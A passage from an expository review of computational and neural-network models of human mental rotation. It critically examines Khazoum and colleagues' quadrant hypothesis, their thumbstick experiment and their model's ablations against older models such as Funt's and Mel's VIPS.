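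In the test, the robot saw one view for one second and then, after a pause, another. One part of the network held the first view while another part replayed the learned sequence, starting from the second. When the replay reached the first view, the two signals together made the decision cells fire, and the robot touched the panel. It responded correctly on 96% of match trials and 88% of the others, although it had no training on rotated pairs.

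McKinstry and colleagues report that response times rose in proportion to the angle, because a larger angle means more views to replay. They measure this angle in the direction of the replay, which can only run anticlockwise, whereas psychologists use the smallest angle between the two views. If the second view is 90° further round than the first, the replay has to pass through 180° and 270° to get back, which takes three steps instead of one. So pairs 90° apart need one step in half of the cases and three in the other half, or two on average. Pairs 180° apart also need two. Plotted against the smallest angle, the robot's times should therefore be flat between 90° and 180°, like those of the program that never reverses.

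The mechanism also can't explain how people rotate an unfamiliar object, which McKinstry and colleagues say the robot can't do. It has no pattern for orientations between the four it has learned, whereas Cooper's participants were no slower at orientations they had never practised. Still, replay might explain how people handle very familiar objects. McKinstry and colleagues predict that people who know a sequence of pictures by heart will take longer to link two pictures that are further apart in it, even if the sequence has nothing to do with rotation. If they are right, response times could rise in a straight line without any rotation.

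### Different mechanisms, similar times

The models had very different amounts of help. Some received the structure of the object, which people have to work out from a picture.

| Model | What it received | Why larger angles take longer | Could it handle new objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosslyn and Shwartz | Stored information about the object | An added limit on step size | Only once they were in its memory |
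| Funt | Endpoints of lines in two drawings | Parts of the shape move only between neighbours | Yes, if they consisted of equal cubes |
| Just and Carpenter | Position and orientation of each visible letter | One small turn per cycle | Yes, other lettered cubes |
| Hamrick and Griffiths | Corners of flat shapes | More actions before a decision | Yes, 20 random shapes |
| Lovett and Schultheis | Outlines of flat shapes | No prediction | Yes, other flat shapes |
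| McKinstry and colleagues | Camera images | More views to replay | No |

Success with new objects means less for a program that does not learn, because every object is equally new to it. The hard part is converting an image into a structure the program can rotate, and most of these models skipped it. Funt's model came closest to doing both the conversion and the rotation, but it relied on every face being a square of the same size. Darwin XIII started from real images but could rotate only the two objects it had been shown. None of the six models took in an ordinary image and rotated an object that was new to it.

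Limited wiring, if–then rules and a search for a good enough match can all produce response times that rise with the angle, so we can't tell from these times alone which mechanism people use. The models differ in their errors, in how long they take to reject a mirror image and in whether a second part of the object takes extra time, but they differ most in the turns they make along the way. Funt's program takes many small steps, always in the right direction. The threshold strategy starts by turning the wrong way in about half of its trials, and Bayesian quadrature may flip the shape over before it finishes turning it.

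## What do people do when they can turn the object by hand?

Nobody can record the turns people make in their heads, so some researchers have let people turn one of the objects by hand and recorded those turns instead. The recordings show which way and how far people turn the object, and when they stop. They are evidence about mental rotation only if people turn objects in their minds in much the same way as they do by hand.

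### A knob and a tennis ball

The first experiment in *Mental and manual rotation* tested this assumption. People compared block figures either by mental rotation alone or while turning one of the figures with a knob. The two figures in each pair differed by a rotation about one of four axes. For three of the axes (left to right, up and down, and front to back), response times rose with the angle in the same way in both conditions.

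Wohlschläger and Wohlschläger concluded that mental and manual rotation share a process that controls how the turn unfolds. But similar times for the two are weak evidence of a shared process, as the older computer models show. Turning an object by hand takes longer at larger angles because the hand moves at a limited speed, and mental rotation could take as long for a different reason.

Gardony, Taylor and Brunyé (2013), in *What Does Physical Rotation Reveal About Mental Rotation?*, recorded how students turned an object as well as how long they took to respond. The researchers put a motion sensor inside a tennis ball, which each of the 32 students held in both hands. When a student turned the ball, one of two Shepard-Metzler objects on a screen turned with it, about any axis. The students said "same" or "different" into a microphone. In another part of the experiment, the students did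 the task without the ball.

People took longer when they turned the object by hand than when they rotated it mentally, but they made fewer errors. In both conditions, response times rose with the angle on match trials but not on mirror trials.

People answered when the objects were still 49° apart on average on match trials and 113° apart on mirror trials, although Gardony and colleagues had expected them to turn the object until it lined up with the other one. When two matching objects started only about 20° apart, people increased the angle between them before answering. Gardony and colleagues suggest that people look for a "canonical difference", an angle between the objects that makes their features easy to compare. They call the idea speculative and base it on earlier findings that people prefer to see objects from slightly to one side, where more surfaces are visible.

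The two averages don't establish what angle people were aiming for. The 49° average measures the size of the remaining angle regardless of direction, so people who aimed for perfect alignment and missed by 49° in different directions would produce the same figure. Missing by that much is plausible with a ball that turns about every axis at once. Such misses don't explain as easily why people moved objects that were nearly aligned, unless they turned the ball because the task seemed to call for it. The 113° average on mirror trials is close to the average of about 126° between two randomly oriented objects, so people may have stopped on those trials without seeking any particular angle.

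The experiment also suggested a difference between turning objects by hand and turning them in the mind. People had the most trouble with objects whose cubes were mostly in two end arms of equal length, but only when they used the ball. Gardony and colleagues point out that the ball always turns the whole object, while people can turn it piece by piece in their minds.

### A thumbstick in virtual reality

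Khazoum and colleagues made the turns easier to interpret by allowing only one axis. Nineteen volunteers aged 22 to 30, most with a background in engineering, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw two Shepard-Metzler objects from slightly above, standing upright as if on a floor. One object was turned 0°, 60°, 120° or 180° about the vertical axis relative to the other, or was its mirror image.

In one condition, the volunteers could only look and answer. In the other, they could also turn the right-hand object about the vertical axis with a thumbstick. While it turned, the object vanished and a small ball moving around a ring showed the angle, so people had to decide on a turn before they saw the result. Each person did 100 trials in each condition, half of them match trials.

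Khazoum and colleagues excluded four people who took unusually long on match trials at 0°, because they had probably been distracted or had misunderstood the task. The remaining 15 people were right on about 91% of trials without the thumbstick and 95% with it. Match trials took 3.72 seconds on average without it and 3.40 seconds with it. The instructions described the thumbstick condition as the second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

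With the thumbstick, people made an average of 1.05 turns per trial, and the average turn was 73.1°. That comes to about 77° of turning per trial, compared with the average of 90° needed for full alignment across the four angles. People almost never turned an object that was already aligned, and even at 180° they averaged fewer than two turns. After the last turn, the object was usually within 45° of alignment.

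These figures include only turns faster than 150° per second, so someone who turned the object at 60° per second, the speed Shepard and Metzler inferred for mental rotation, would be counted as not turning it. But if fast turns account for about 77° out of 90°, slow ones cannot have added much.

For match trials on which people used the thumbstick and answered correctly, Khazoum and colleagues divided the response time into three parts:

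- Planning, before the first turn, took about 1.75 seconds at every angle.
- Turning took longer at larger angles.
- Deciding, after the last turn, took about 1 second at every angle.

Planning time stayed constant as the angle grew, so turning the object by hand seems to have replaced turning it mentally. If people had first turned the object in their minds at 60° per second, then used the thumbstick to confirm the result, planning would have taken 2 seconds longer at 180° than at 60°. People also seem to have known roughly which turn they needed without trying it out in their minds.

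It also means that the rise in response time came from the turning itself, and how long that takes depends partly on the thumbstick. Khazoum and colleagues argue that mental rotation and turning the object by hand share a process because response times rose with the angle in both. That similarity is weak evidence if people spent the extra time moving a thumbstick in one condition and imagining a turn in the other.

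Without the thumbstick, people took longer to answer at 180° than at 120°, but with it they took about the same time at both angles. The time they spent turning the object still grew between these angles, perhaps because the breakdown leaves out trials on which people answered without turning it. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that the brain needs more time for larger mental turns, whereas people can make any turn quickly with a thumbstick.

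This explanation seems to conflict with their view that people can jump an imagined object straight to a new orientation, because a larger jump need not take longer. The two are compatible if a "jump" only means that people choose the whole turn in advance, since the brain might still carry it out gradually. In that case, the thumbstick shows which turns people choose, but not whether the imagined object passes through the orientations in between.

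However, the difference between the conditions may not need a special explanation. In the virtual-reality experiment by Tang and colleagues, people could not turn the objects by hand, yet their response times also levelled off after 120°. The thumbstick experiment had 15 people, so the difference it found could easily be partly due to chance.

At any given angle, Khazoum and colleagues found no correlation between the number of turns and the time people took. This result is harder to fit into any account in which people turn the object, look at it and decide whether to turn it again, because each extra turn should then add to the response time.

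### A description for each quadrant

People usually made one large turn and answered when the objects were only roughly aligned. To explain this, Khazoum and colleagues propose the quadrant hypothesis, which divides the circle of viewing angles into four 90° quadrants with boundaries at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. They assume that a person describes an object in the same way throughout a quadrant. For example, an arm that points directly away from the viewer counts as pointing "back", and still does after a turn of 30°. After a turn of 60°, it counts as pointing "right" or "left". People would then only have to bring both objects into the same quadrant, so a rough turn would be enough.

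The description lists the nine steps that lead from each of the ten cubes to the next, starting with the cube nearest the viewer. Each step goes up (U), down (D), back (B), forward (F), left (L) or right (R). For example, UUBBBRRDD means two steps up, three back, two right and two down.

If this object makes a quarter turn clockwise, as seen from above, every step back becomes a step to the right, right becomes forward, forward becomes left, and left becomes back. Up and down stay the same. UUBBBRRDD therefore becomes UURRRFFDD. The object's left-right mirror image starts out as UUBBBLLDD and changes by the same rule:

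| Clockwise turn | Original object | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| None | UUBBBRRDD | UUBBBLLDD |
| 90° | UURRRFFDD | UURRRBBDD |
| 180° | UUFFFLLDD | UUFFFRRDD |
| 270° | UULLLBBDD | UULLLFFDD |

No description appears in both columns, so no quarter turn can make the mirror image match the original. Suppose a person sees UUBBBRRDD on the left and UURRRBBDD on the right. The three-cube stretch goes back in the first object and right in the second, so the second needs a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes its description to UUBBBLLDD. The objects now differ only where one goes right and the other goes left, so they are mirror images.

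The table always starts from the same cube, but the rule is to start with the cube nearest the viewer, which can change when the object turns. After the first quarter turn, the original object's other end is closer to the viewer. Starting from that end, the description is UUBBLLLDD, with the three-cube stretch third instead of second. Someone using the code would therefore also have to keep track of which end they had started from.

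The hypothesis predicts how many turns people need. Objects 0° apart are always in the same quadrant, and objects 120° or 180° apart never are. Objects 60° apart share a quadrant a third of the time, depending on where the first one is. People should therefore make no turns at 0°, an average of two thirds of a turn at 60°, and one turn at 120° and 180°. The equal predictions for 120° and 180° fit the similar response times at those angles with the thumbstick. But the predicted average across all angles is 0.67 turns per trial, while people made 1.05, and they made more turns at 180° than at 120°. Some of the extra turns may be corrections after a clumsy push on the thumbstick.

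### A code, or tolerance for small angles?

People could also stop at a rough alignment without using a symbolic description, if they compare two spatial images and can tolerate a moderate angle between them. The 45° range, which Khazoum and colleagues take as a sign of a symbolic code, fits this simpler explanation at least as well.

The two explanations make different predictions for some pairs. Suppose one object stands at 40° and the other at 50°. They are only 10° apart, so someone who tolerates small angles can compare them without turning either. Under the quadrant hypothesis, the objects have different descriptions because they are on opposite sides of the 45° boundary, so the person has to turn one. Objects at −40° and 40° are 80° apart, so someone who tolerates only small angles would probably turn one, but the quadrant hypothesis predicts no turn because they share a quadrant.

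The quadrant hypothesis doesn't predict that people will stop within 45° of alignment either, because two objects in the same quadrant can be almost 90° apart. If people turned objects to random positions within the right quadrant, a quarter of the pairs would end up more than 45° apart. Centring each quadrant on the other object, instead of fixing it relative to the viewer, would restore the prediction. But "in the same quadrant" would then mean "within 45°", and the final positions could not distinguish a quadrant code from a tolerance for misalignment.

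The constant decision time is compatible with some mental rotation after the last turn by hand, although Khazoum and colleagues conclude from it that there is none. If people stop equally close to alignment whatever the starting angle, any mental rotation they still have to do will also take equally long. For example, if the final positions are spread evenly over the 45° on either side of alignment, the average remaining angle is 22.5°. Rotating through that angle at 60° per second would take less than 0.4 seconds, which fits within the 1 second that people took to decide.

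A better test would compare the decision time with the remaining angle on each trial. If people finish the turn in their minds, the decision should take longer with each additional degree that remains. If they use quadrants, it should take the same time for every angle within a quadrant.

The small number of turns is better evidence, because it counts against some of the older models. A person who searched by turning the object a little at a time, as in the threshold strategy that Hamrick and Griffiths tested, would make many turns and would often start in the wrong direction. Khazoum and colleagues found that people typically chose the shorter way round. They must therefore have extracted some information from the two views about roughly how to turn the object, though not necessarily a list of directions. Funt's program calculated the whole turn from a 3D model without any symbolic description,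 and a person might do so by noticing where the longest arm points.

The design of the experiment may also have encouraged rough alignment. People could not see the object while it turned and had only the ball on the ring to guide them. They were also told to answer quickly and to use the thumbstick as an aid: "The goal is not to align both the shapes". With instructions to align the shapes carefully, they might have stopped much closer to 0°. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the students with the tennis ball also stopped well short of alignment, although they could see the object throughout. But the tennis ball had its own difficulties, so the two experiments do not establish a natural stopping point.

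People also differed in which trials they found hard. Khazoum and colleagues arranged the sessions so that two people saw each series of trials, and the number of turns on a given trial varied inconsistently between people. This is a further problem for the idea that everyone used the same fixed quadrants, because a given pair of objects should then need the same number of turns for everyone. In the thumbstick condition, the two people's response times correlated at 0.52 when the objects were already aligned, but only at 0.23 to 0.36 at the other angles.

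The two groups of people overlapped in their errors only slightly more than chance would predict. Over 550 trials, one group made 21 errors and the other made 29. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect both groups to get the same trial wrong about once. Khazoum and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.163, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which works out to five shared errors.

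This means that the evidence for the quadrant hypothesis comes from averages over many trials, which can hide differences between individual attempts. It does not refute the hypothesis, because each comparison is between single attempts by two people, and the same person might respond differently to the same pair on another day. People might also use different codes or switch between strategies.

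The averages rest on little data. Each of the 15 people did about a dozen match trials at each angle with the thumbstick, and the analysis of response times left out the trials they got wrong. It also left out all mirror trials, and the tennis-ball experiment suggests that people behave quite differently on those.

The single axis also made it unusually easy to choose a turn. People knew that the object would always turn about the vertical axis, so they only had to choose a direction and a distance. If it could turn about any axis, its arms could line up with the six directions in 24 ways, and the code would need 24 descriptions instead of four. People might then need more turns or a different method. Khazoum and colleagues list the single axis and the use of only one family of objects among the limitations of their work.

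They also accept that people may not use this exact code, and treat it as a workable simplification. It is precise enough to train a neural network on, and the network's turns can then be compared with people's.

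## How does a neural network built to model mental rotation work, and does it behave like people?

The quadrant hypothesis takes the description of an object for granted. A person sees a drawing, not a list of directions, and has to get from one to the other before comparing anything. Khazoum and colleagues built a neural network that starts from the images, so that they could test the whole process and compare its turns with people's. The network has three parts:

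- An encoder converts each image into a volume, a three-dimensional grid of numbers.
- A description network converts the volume into nine direction symbols, such as UUBBBRRDD.
- A decision network compares the symbols for the two objects and gives one of five outputs: "same", "mirror", or a turn of 90°, −90° or 180° about the vertical axis.

If the decision network outputs a turn, the program applies it to one object's volume, converts the turned volume into symbols again and repeats the comparison. The loop ends when the network outputs "same" or "mirror". If that hasn't happened after six turns, the trial counts as a failure.

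### A volume that turns like an object

The encoder is the equivariant network by Dupont and colleagues. It turns an image of 128 × 128 pixels into a volume of 32 × 32 × 32 points with 64 numbers at each point, or about two million numbers in total. Nobody decides in advance what the 64 numbers at a point stand for.

The program turns the volume using ordinary geometry, multiplying the coordinates of its points by a rotation matrix. The turned points usually fall between grid points, so the program fills in the grid by blending neighbouring values.

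This only helps if the numbers sit where the parts of the object are. To achieve that, Dupont and colleagues train the network on pairs of images of the same object, together with the rotation *R* from one view to the other. The encoder *f* converts the images *x*₁ and *x*₂ into volumes *z*₁ and *z*₂. The program turns each volume to the other's viewpoint, and a further network, *g*, converts the turned volumes back into images. Training reduces the difference between these images and the real ones:

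error = ‖*x*₂ − *g*(*R* · *z*₁)‖ + ‖*x*₁ − *g*(*R*⁻¹ · *z*₂)‖

The volume from the first view, once turned, has to produce the second view, and vice versa. If an arm of the object points away from the viewer but the encoder places it flat against the picture, the arm would end up in the wrong place after a 90° turn, and the error would be large. The network therefore learns to lay out the volume roughly like the object, although it never receives the object's three-dimensional shape.

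The network needs to know the rotation between the two views during training, but not which side of an object counts as its front. Dupont and colleagues tested this by turning every car in a set of images by a random amount, so that the cars no longer had a common front. The images from a rival method that relies on a common front became clearly worse, while those from their own network did not. This makes the design more plausible as a model of people, who can feel how far they have turned an unfamiliar object in their hands but can't know which side counts as its front.

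A single image doesn't show the back of an object, so the encoder has to guess it. Dupont and colleagues found that their network produced sharp images for views close to the original and blurred ones for distant views, and that it sometimes lost thin parts or detached the handle of a mug. The hidden parts of Shepard-Metzler objects are easier to guess, because these objects always have ten equal cubes and three bends. Khazoum and colleagues trained their encoder on 50,000 images, 250 for each of 200 such objects, so it could learn what the hidden parts are likely to be.

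### From the volume to nine symbols

The description network cuts the volume into 64 blocks and processes them with a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part. It then outputs the nine directions one at a time, basing each choice partly on the earlier ones. Each direction has six options, so there are about ten million possible sequences, and the network is very unlikely to guess the right one by chance.

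Khazoum and colleagues labeled every training image with the correct string. An object can stand on any of six sides, and each position has four descriptions, one per quadrant. The 200 objects therefore had 4,800 descriptions, and 42 images of each made 201,600 training images. All 42 had the same string, whether the object stood in the middle of the quadrant or close to its edge, so the network learned the quadrants from its labels rather than discovering them.

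### One trial, step by step

For example, an object is described as UUBBBRRDD when its angle is within a particular quadrant. If we measure the angle clockwise from the middle of that quadrant, the nearest boundaries are at −45° and 45°. In this example, the left-hand object is at 20° and the right-hand one, which is identical, is at 80°.

1. The encoder converts both images into volumes.
2. The description network outputs UUBBBRRDD for the left-hand object. The right-hand object is in the next quadrant, where its other end is closer to the viewer, so its string is UUBBLLLDD.
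3. The decision network outputs a quarter turn anticlockwise.
4. The program turns the right-hand volume by 90°, which takes the object from 80° to −10°.
5. The description network now outputs UUBBBRRDD for this object too, and the decision network outputs "same".

The objects are still 30° apart at the end, but they are in the same quadrant. If the right-hand object had been a mirror image, its string after the turn would have been UUBBBLLDD, and the model would have output "mirror". Unlike some older programs, the model therefore doesn't have to try a full circle of angles before rejecting a mirror pair.

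The loop also deals with the problem of the starting cube. The volume contains both ends of the object, so the description network can start from whichever is closer after the turn. This is a practical reason to turn the volume rather than the symbols, but Khazoum and colleagues say that the turns could have acted on the symbols directly, and that they don't know whether the volume is fully necessary.

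Khazoum and colleagues trained the decision network on 38,400 pairs, half of them mirror pairs. For two objects in the same quadrant, the correct output was "same" or "mirror". For all others, it was the difference between their quadrants. No volume turned during this training, so their conference slides call the sequence of turns "emergent". This is true only in a limited sense, because the network learned to output the quadrant difference, but the researchers wrote the rule that converts that output into a turn.

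### Accuracy and number of turns

Khazoum and colleagues tested the model on 58 objects that were not used to train any part of it. These were the shapes from the virtual-reality experiment, seen from the same height but not at exactly the same angles. The model was right on 96.13% of trials (96.39% of match trials and 95.87% of mirror trials). People had scored 95.33% with the thumbstick and 91.14% without it.

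On match trials that it got right, the model made an average of 0.00 turns at 0°, 0.71 at 60°, and 1.03 at both 120° and 180°. These numbers follow almost entirely from the quadrants. Imagine the first object at a random place in its quadrant, and the second one δ degrees further round. The second object is in a different quadrant if the first is less than δ degrees from the boundary ahead of it. Since a quadrant is 90° wide, this happens with probability:

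δ ÷ 90, for angles up to 90°

For a pair 60° apart, the probability of needing a turn is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67. Objects more than 90° apart can never share a quadrant, so the model always has to make a turn. One turn is enough, because the decision network can choose a half turn when the objects are two quadrants apart. A perfect version of the model would average 0, 0.67, 1 and 1 turns. The real model made slightly more, presumably because it sometimes misread an object and had to correct the error.

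Khazoum and colleagues turn these counts into response times by assuming that every turn takes the same time. The resulting times increase from 0° to 120°, a rise the researchers describe as approximately linear, but do not differ between 120° and 180°. The rise is not very straight, since more than two thirds of it comes in the first 60°, where a straight line would have half.

They suggest that larger turns might take the brain longer. This would repair the model better than they claim. The number of quadrant boundaries between two objects δ degrees apart averages δ ÷ 90, and each boundary requires 90° of turning, so the average amount of turning is exactly δ. If the model turned its volume at 60° per second, its average times would form a perfect straight line. The table shows both versions, with 1 second for everything other than turning:

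| Angular disparity | Average number of turns | Time if every turn takes 2 s | Time if turning runs at 60° per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 30° | 0.33 | 1.67 s | 1.5 s |
| 60° | 0.67 | 2.33 s | 2 s |
| 90° | 1 | 3 s | 2.5 s |
| 120° | 1 | 3 s | 3 s |
| 150° | 1 | 3 s | 3.5 s |
| 180° | 1 | 3 s | 4 s |

The times in the last column form a straight line, like the one Shepard and Metzler found in 1971. The column before it looks more like the pattern Eich and colleagues found in undergraduates, where the times level off. The model can fit either pattern, depending on how long a turn takes, so the average times aren't a strong test of it.

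### Individual trials

Single trials are a harder test. At 60° per second, a 60° pair would take 1 second on the third of trials where the objects share a quadrant and 2.5 seconds on the rest, so no trial would take the average of 2 seconds. Every 180° pair would take 4 seconds, but some people answered quickly at 180°, which is one of Khazoum and colleagues' main reasons for rejecting a constant speed. Both versions also predict that at 60°, people who made a turn would take longer than people who made none, but the experiment found no such relationship at any given angle.

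The model's turns also differ from people's in size. It cannot turn an object by less than 90°. If it followed the hypothesis perfectly, it would average 0.67 turns of 135° per trial, for a total of 90°. People turned the object by a similar total, about 77°, but averaged 1.05 turns of 73.1°. This looks more like an approximate turn with an occasional correction than a jump between quadrants.

The model and people also differ in where they stop rotating. For a pair 180° apart, the model makes a half turn and lines the objects up exactly, while people stopped at various angles on either side of alignment. For a pair 120° apart, the model makes a quarter turn two thirds of the time and ends 30° short. The other third of the time, the objects are two quadrants apart, so it makes a half turn and ends 60° past alignment. People usually stopped within 45° of alignment. Khazoum and colleagues compared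 the number of turns but not the final angles, although they had recorded these for people and could have calculated them for the model.

People took about 0.8 seconds longer on mirror trials than on match trials, with or without the thumbstick. The model does not explain this difference, because Khazoum and colleagues trained it to bring both mirror and match pairs into the same quadrant and then choose between two outputs.

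The model's errors also differed from people's. On the 550 trials that both groups of people had done, the model was as accurate as the better group. Its agreement scores with the two groups were 0.01 and 0.08, which correspond to one and three shared mistakes. Chance alone would produce about one with each group. The groups agreed only weakly with each other, so no model could have predicted their errors very well, but this one hardly predicted them at all.

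The model always gives the same response to the same pair of images, so it cannot reproduce the variation between one person's attempts. Khazoum and colleagues attribute part of that variation to fatigue, changes of strategy and clumsy use of the thumbstick. They also tried to model people's individual trials, but people differed too much for them to draw any clear conclusion.

### What happens without each part

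Khazoum and colleagues removed or replaced each part of the model in turn. The accuracies below are for new objects:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.13% |
| Ordinary image networks | About 50% |
| No volume | No usable descriptions |
| No description network, random filter instead | 38.46% |
| Only the first step of the description network | 36.14% |
| Description network without its symbol output | 90.71% |
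| No turns | 97.03% |
| One-layer decision network, with turns | 96.05% |
| One-layer decision network, no turns | 86.23% |

Some versions did worse than guessing, which is possible because a trial without a "same" or "mirror" after six turns counts as wrong.

**Ordinary image networks** process each image separately, then compare the results and answer "same" or "mirror". Khazoum and colleagues tried five of them, and all failed on new objects turned in depth. Starting with small angles and working up to large ones did not help, and neither did a different training objective. But these networks had far less to learn from, with only 2,048 pairs labeled "same" or "mirror". The mental rotation model's decision network alone trained on 38,400 pairs, and the model also learned from 201,600 images with correct descriptions. The ordinary networks' failure therefore shows that the task is hard to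 learn from a small number of answers, but not that a network needs volumes or symbols to learn it.

**Without the volume**, the description network received the image directly and could not learn to describe the object reliably. This is a little surprising, since the encoder computes the volume from the same image and cannot add information about that particular object. But the encoder has learned from pairs of views how flat patterns relate to solid shapes. The result is good evidence that this training helps, though a larger network or more images might have made up for its absence.

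When Khazoum and colleagues replaced the whole description network with a random filter, the model failed. This was a severe test, because the filter reduced two million numbers to 54 without having learned which ones matter. The model did no better when they kept only the step that cuts the volume into blocks. But when they also kept the transformer that processes the blocks, and removed only the part that writes out the nine symbols, accuracy was still 90.71%. So the decision network can work without a string of symbols, but it needs the information that the transformer learned to pick out by training on symbols.

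This version made more mistakes at 60° and 120° than at the other angles, probably because the right output for a match pair at those two angles depends on where the quadrant boundaries are. At 0° or 180°, the objects are always zero or two quadrants apart, wherever the boundaries are. The written symbols may help by making the boundaries sharper.

None of these versions tests the simplest alternative, which is to rotate one volume and compare it directly with the other, allowing for moderate misalignment. Funt's program did this in 1983 with its own kind of 3D model. Until someone tries it with the learned volumes, removing the symbols can't show whether people stop at a rough alignment because they use a code or because they tolerate small differences in angle.

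For a version without turns, Khazoum and colleagues trained the decision network to output only "same" or "mirror", whatever quadrants the objects were in. It was right on 97.03% of the 11,136 test trials, making about 100 fewer mistakes than the full model. Since an object and its mirror image have no description in common, the decision network can learn which pairs of strings go together without any step that corresponds to a turn.

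This ablation is the most important because the model is no less accurate without the turns, which are the part meant to explain mental rotation. The only reason to include them is that people turn things.

Turning does help when the decision network has one layer instead of three. This smaller network was right 96.05% of the time with turns. Without them, it was right 86.23% of the time and made about three and a half times as many mistakes. Once two objects are in the same quadrant, their strings agree symbol by symbol if the objects match, which is easier to check than whether one string is a turned version of the other.

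Khazoum and colleagues rightly call this a slight computational advantage. Each turn saves two layers in by far the smallest part of the model, but requires the program to rotate two million numbers and run the description network again. Turning reduces how much the decision network has to learn, but not the total amount of computation.

### Why would anyone turn the object?

The version without turns raises the question of why people spend several seconds mentally rotating one of the objects if two descriptions are enough to find the answer.

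Khazoum and colleagues answer that turning also reveals the angle between the objects. This has some appeal, because knowing the angle helps someone pick an object up or fit it into a gap. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) goes too far in treating orientation as necessary for the task itself. It argues that a completely rotation-invariant representation would discard information needed for the comparison, but such a representation can still keep an object's handedness.

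The usefulness of the angle is a reason to keep track of orientation, but not to carry out the turn. In the full model, the decision network outputs the difference between the quadrants before anything turns, and the turn is based on this approximate angle. People in the thumbstick experiment also seem to have chosen the right turn in advance. A turn might still show whether the first estimate was correct, or make it more exact.

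A better reason for people to turn objects mentally may be that they have had no training on the task. The version without turns learned which strings belong together by training on tens of thousands of pairs. A person seeing Shepard-Metzler objects for the first time hasn't learned this, but has a lifetime of experience with how solid things look as they turn. Turning one object until an ordinary comparison works would let that person use a general skill on an unfamiliar shape. The result with the one-layer network fits this idea, since turning made the final comparison simpler.

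If this explanation is right, people should stop mentally rotating shapes once they have practised them enough. Tarr and Pinker's volunteers did roughly this at the orientations they had practised. But they were naming shapes, and a stronger test would ask people whether two shapes match or are mirror images.

Tasks also differ in whether they require mental rotation. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (Aubret and Triesch, 2025) shows that a simple recognition strategy can solve some of the tasks psychologists use to look for mental rotation in young children. In these tasks, researchers measure whether a child who has got used to one object looks longer at its mirror image. The strategy failed when Aubret and Triesch made the tasks more like those for adults. The version of Khazoum and colleagues' model without rotation could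 solve adult-like tasks, but only with descriptions it had learned from labelled examples.

### How a brain might turn the volume

The program rotates an object by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, which neurons are unlikely to do. Khazoum and colleagues propose a circuit that could do the same job. Each neuron connects to its neighbours in a map of space through gates that are normally closed. When a decision-making region, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, opens the gates for a turn, activity passes from neighbour to neighbour, and the represented object turns until the gates close. A larger turn takes longer because the activity has further to travel.

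The proposal is speculative and not part of the working model, but two older programs show that something like it can work. Funt's processors also passed parts of a shape only to their neighbours. *A Connectionist Learning Model for 3-Dimensional Mental Rotation, Zoom, and Pan* (Mel, 1986) describes a network called VIPS that is even closer to the proposal, because it learned its connections. VIPS has about 16,000 simple units arranged in a flat map of the visual field. Each unit responds to a short line with a particular position, slope and depth. The depth comes from the difference between the views of two simulated eyes.

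VIPS learned from how its view changed as it circled simple objects in steps of 10°. If one unit was regularly active just before another during this movement, the connection from the first to the second became stronger. A signal for the movement controlled whether the connection was open. Mel's example of the resulting connections comes from 60 views, such as five parallelograms in 12 positions each. After training, the network could simulate the movement without further visual input. Given a view of a new object and the signal for "circle to the left", each unit calculated its next state from its neighbours, and the whole image moved on by one step. A 90° turn would take nine steps and a 180° turn 18, so the time rises with the angle.

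VIPS also shows that such a circuit needs a separate set of connections for each kind of movement, and Mel had implemented only one set. The objects in the virtual-reality experiment always turned about the vertical axis, so two sets would be enough, one for each direction. People can imagine turns about many axes, and it is unclear how many sets a brain could hold, or whether it could combine a few common turns to produce an unusual one.

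Khazoum and colleagues suggest that the rotation may happen in the primary visual cortex, but the brain scans that Zacks reviewed point more consistently to the parietal cortex. The primary visual cortex is also a two-dimensional map of what the eyes see, whereas the model rotates a three-dimensional volume. VIPS suggests that a two-dimensional map could be enough if its units also respond to depth, but then the brain would be rotating something rather different from the model's grid.

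### How much of the agreement is built in?

The model and people agree best on the number of turns, which is also the result that Khazoum and colleagues' design constrained most. They chose the quadrants, labelled the training images by quadrant, trained the decision network to report differences between quadrants, and allowed only turns that move an object by whole quadrants. Any network that learned these labels well would make about 0, 0.67, 1 and 1 turns.

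They also based the quadrant hypothesis on how people used the thumbstick. Comparing the model with the same recordings shows that the hypothesis can reproduce the data that suggested it, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A new experiment could test it properly. For instance, pairs 80° apart should need a turn on 89% of trials, and pairs 100° apart on every trial. Pairs that stand close together on either side of a boundary would provide an even better test.

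The network demonstrates that the steps in the hypothesis can work together. Its accuracy on new objects shows that, at least for this family of shapes, a system can recover a full description from one picture of an object it has never seen, even with some of the cubes hidden, and that the description survives a rotation of the internal volume. Both were open to doubt before the network existed.

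Khazoum and colleagues report that the trained model cannot generalise beyond the family of 288 objects with ten cubes and three bends, 200 of which were used to train it. They think it unlikely that people would need so many examples, and suggest that the brain might describe unfamiliar objects by combining parts it already knows. The model's training also included help that people don't get, above all the correct string of directions for every image. All three parts of the model learned by backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through a network and which most researchers consider implausible for a brain.

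Khazoum and colleagues tested the full model only on rotations in depth about the vertical axis, but half of the original experiment used rotations in the picture plane. The model might not work on those without further training. Dupont and colleagues say that their network doesn't generalise to viewpoints missing from its training, such as those of a camera rolling onto its side, and a rolling camera produces the same image as an object rotating in the picture plane.

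The model's mechanism allows predictions that a formula for response times does not. The description network outputs one symbol per step, so a longer object should take longer to describe. Khazoum and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments in which people took longer over objects with more cubes. The model also has to describe the object again after every turn. Extra cubes should therefore raise the intercept, because of the first description. They should also raise the response-time slope, because larger angles more often require a turn and a new description. An object with 20 cubes would need 19 symbols per description instead of nine. These predictions apply to the model's design rather than to the trained network, which would have to learn such objects from scratch.

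### Is it the first mechanistic model?

Khazoum and colleagues originally presented their work as the first mechanistic model of human mental rotation. Taken literally, this is wrong. More than 40 years earlier, Funt's 1983 program had parts and steps that explained why larger turns took longer, and so did Just and Carpenter's 1984 simulation.

It is also not the first neural network built to model mental rotation. Mel's 1986 network learned to rotate unfamiliar objects, but its task was to simulate the change of view, not to tell objects from their mirror images. The robot Darwin XIII matched views by replaying sequences through simulated neurons. Weinshall, Edelman and Bulthoff built a network that organises itself by storing views of objects and recognises a new view by comparing it directly with the stored ones. They report, with some surprise, that this was enough to reproduce the effects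 of mental rotation on recognition.

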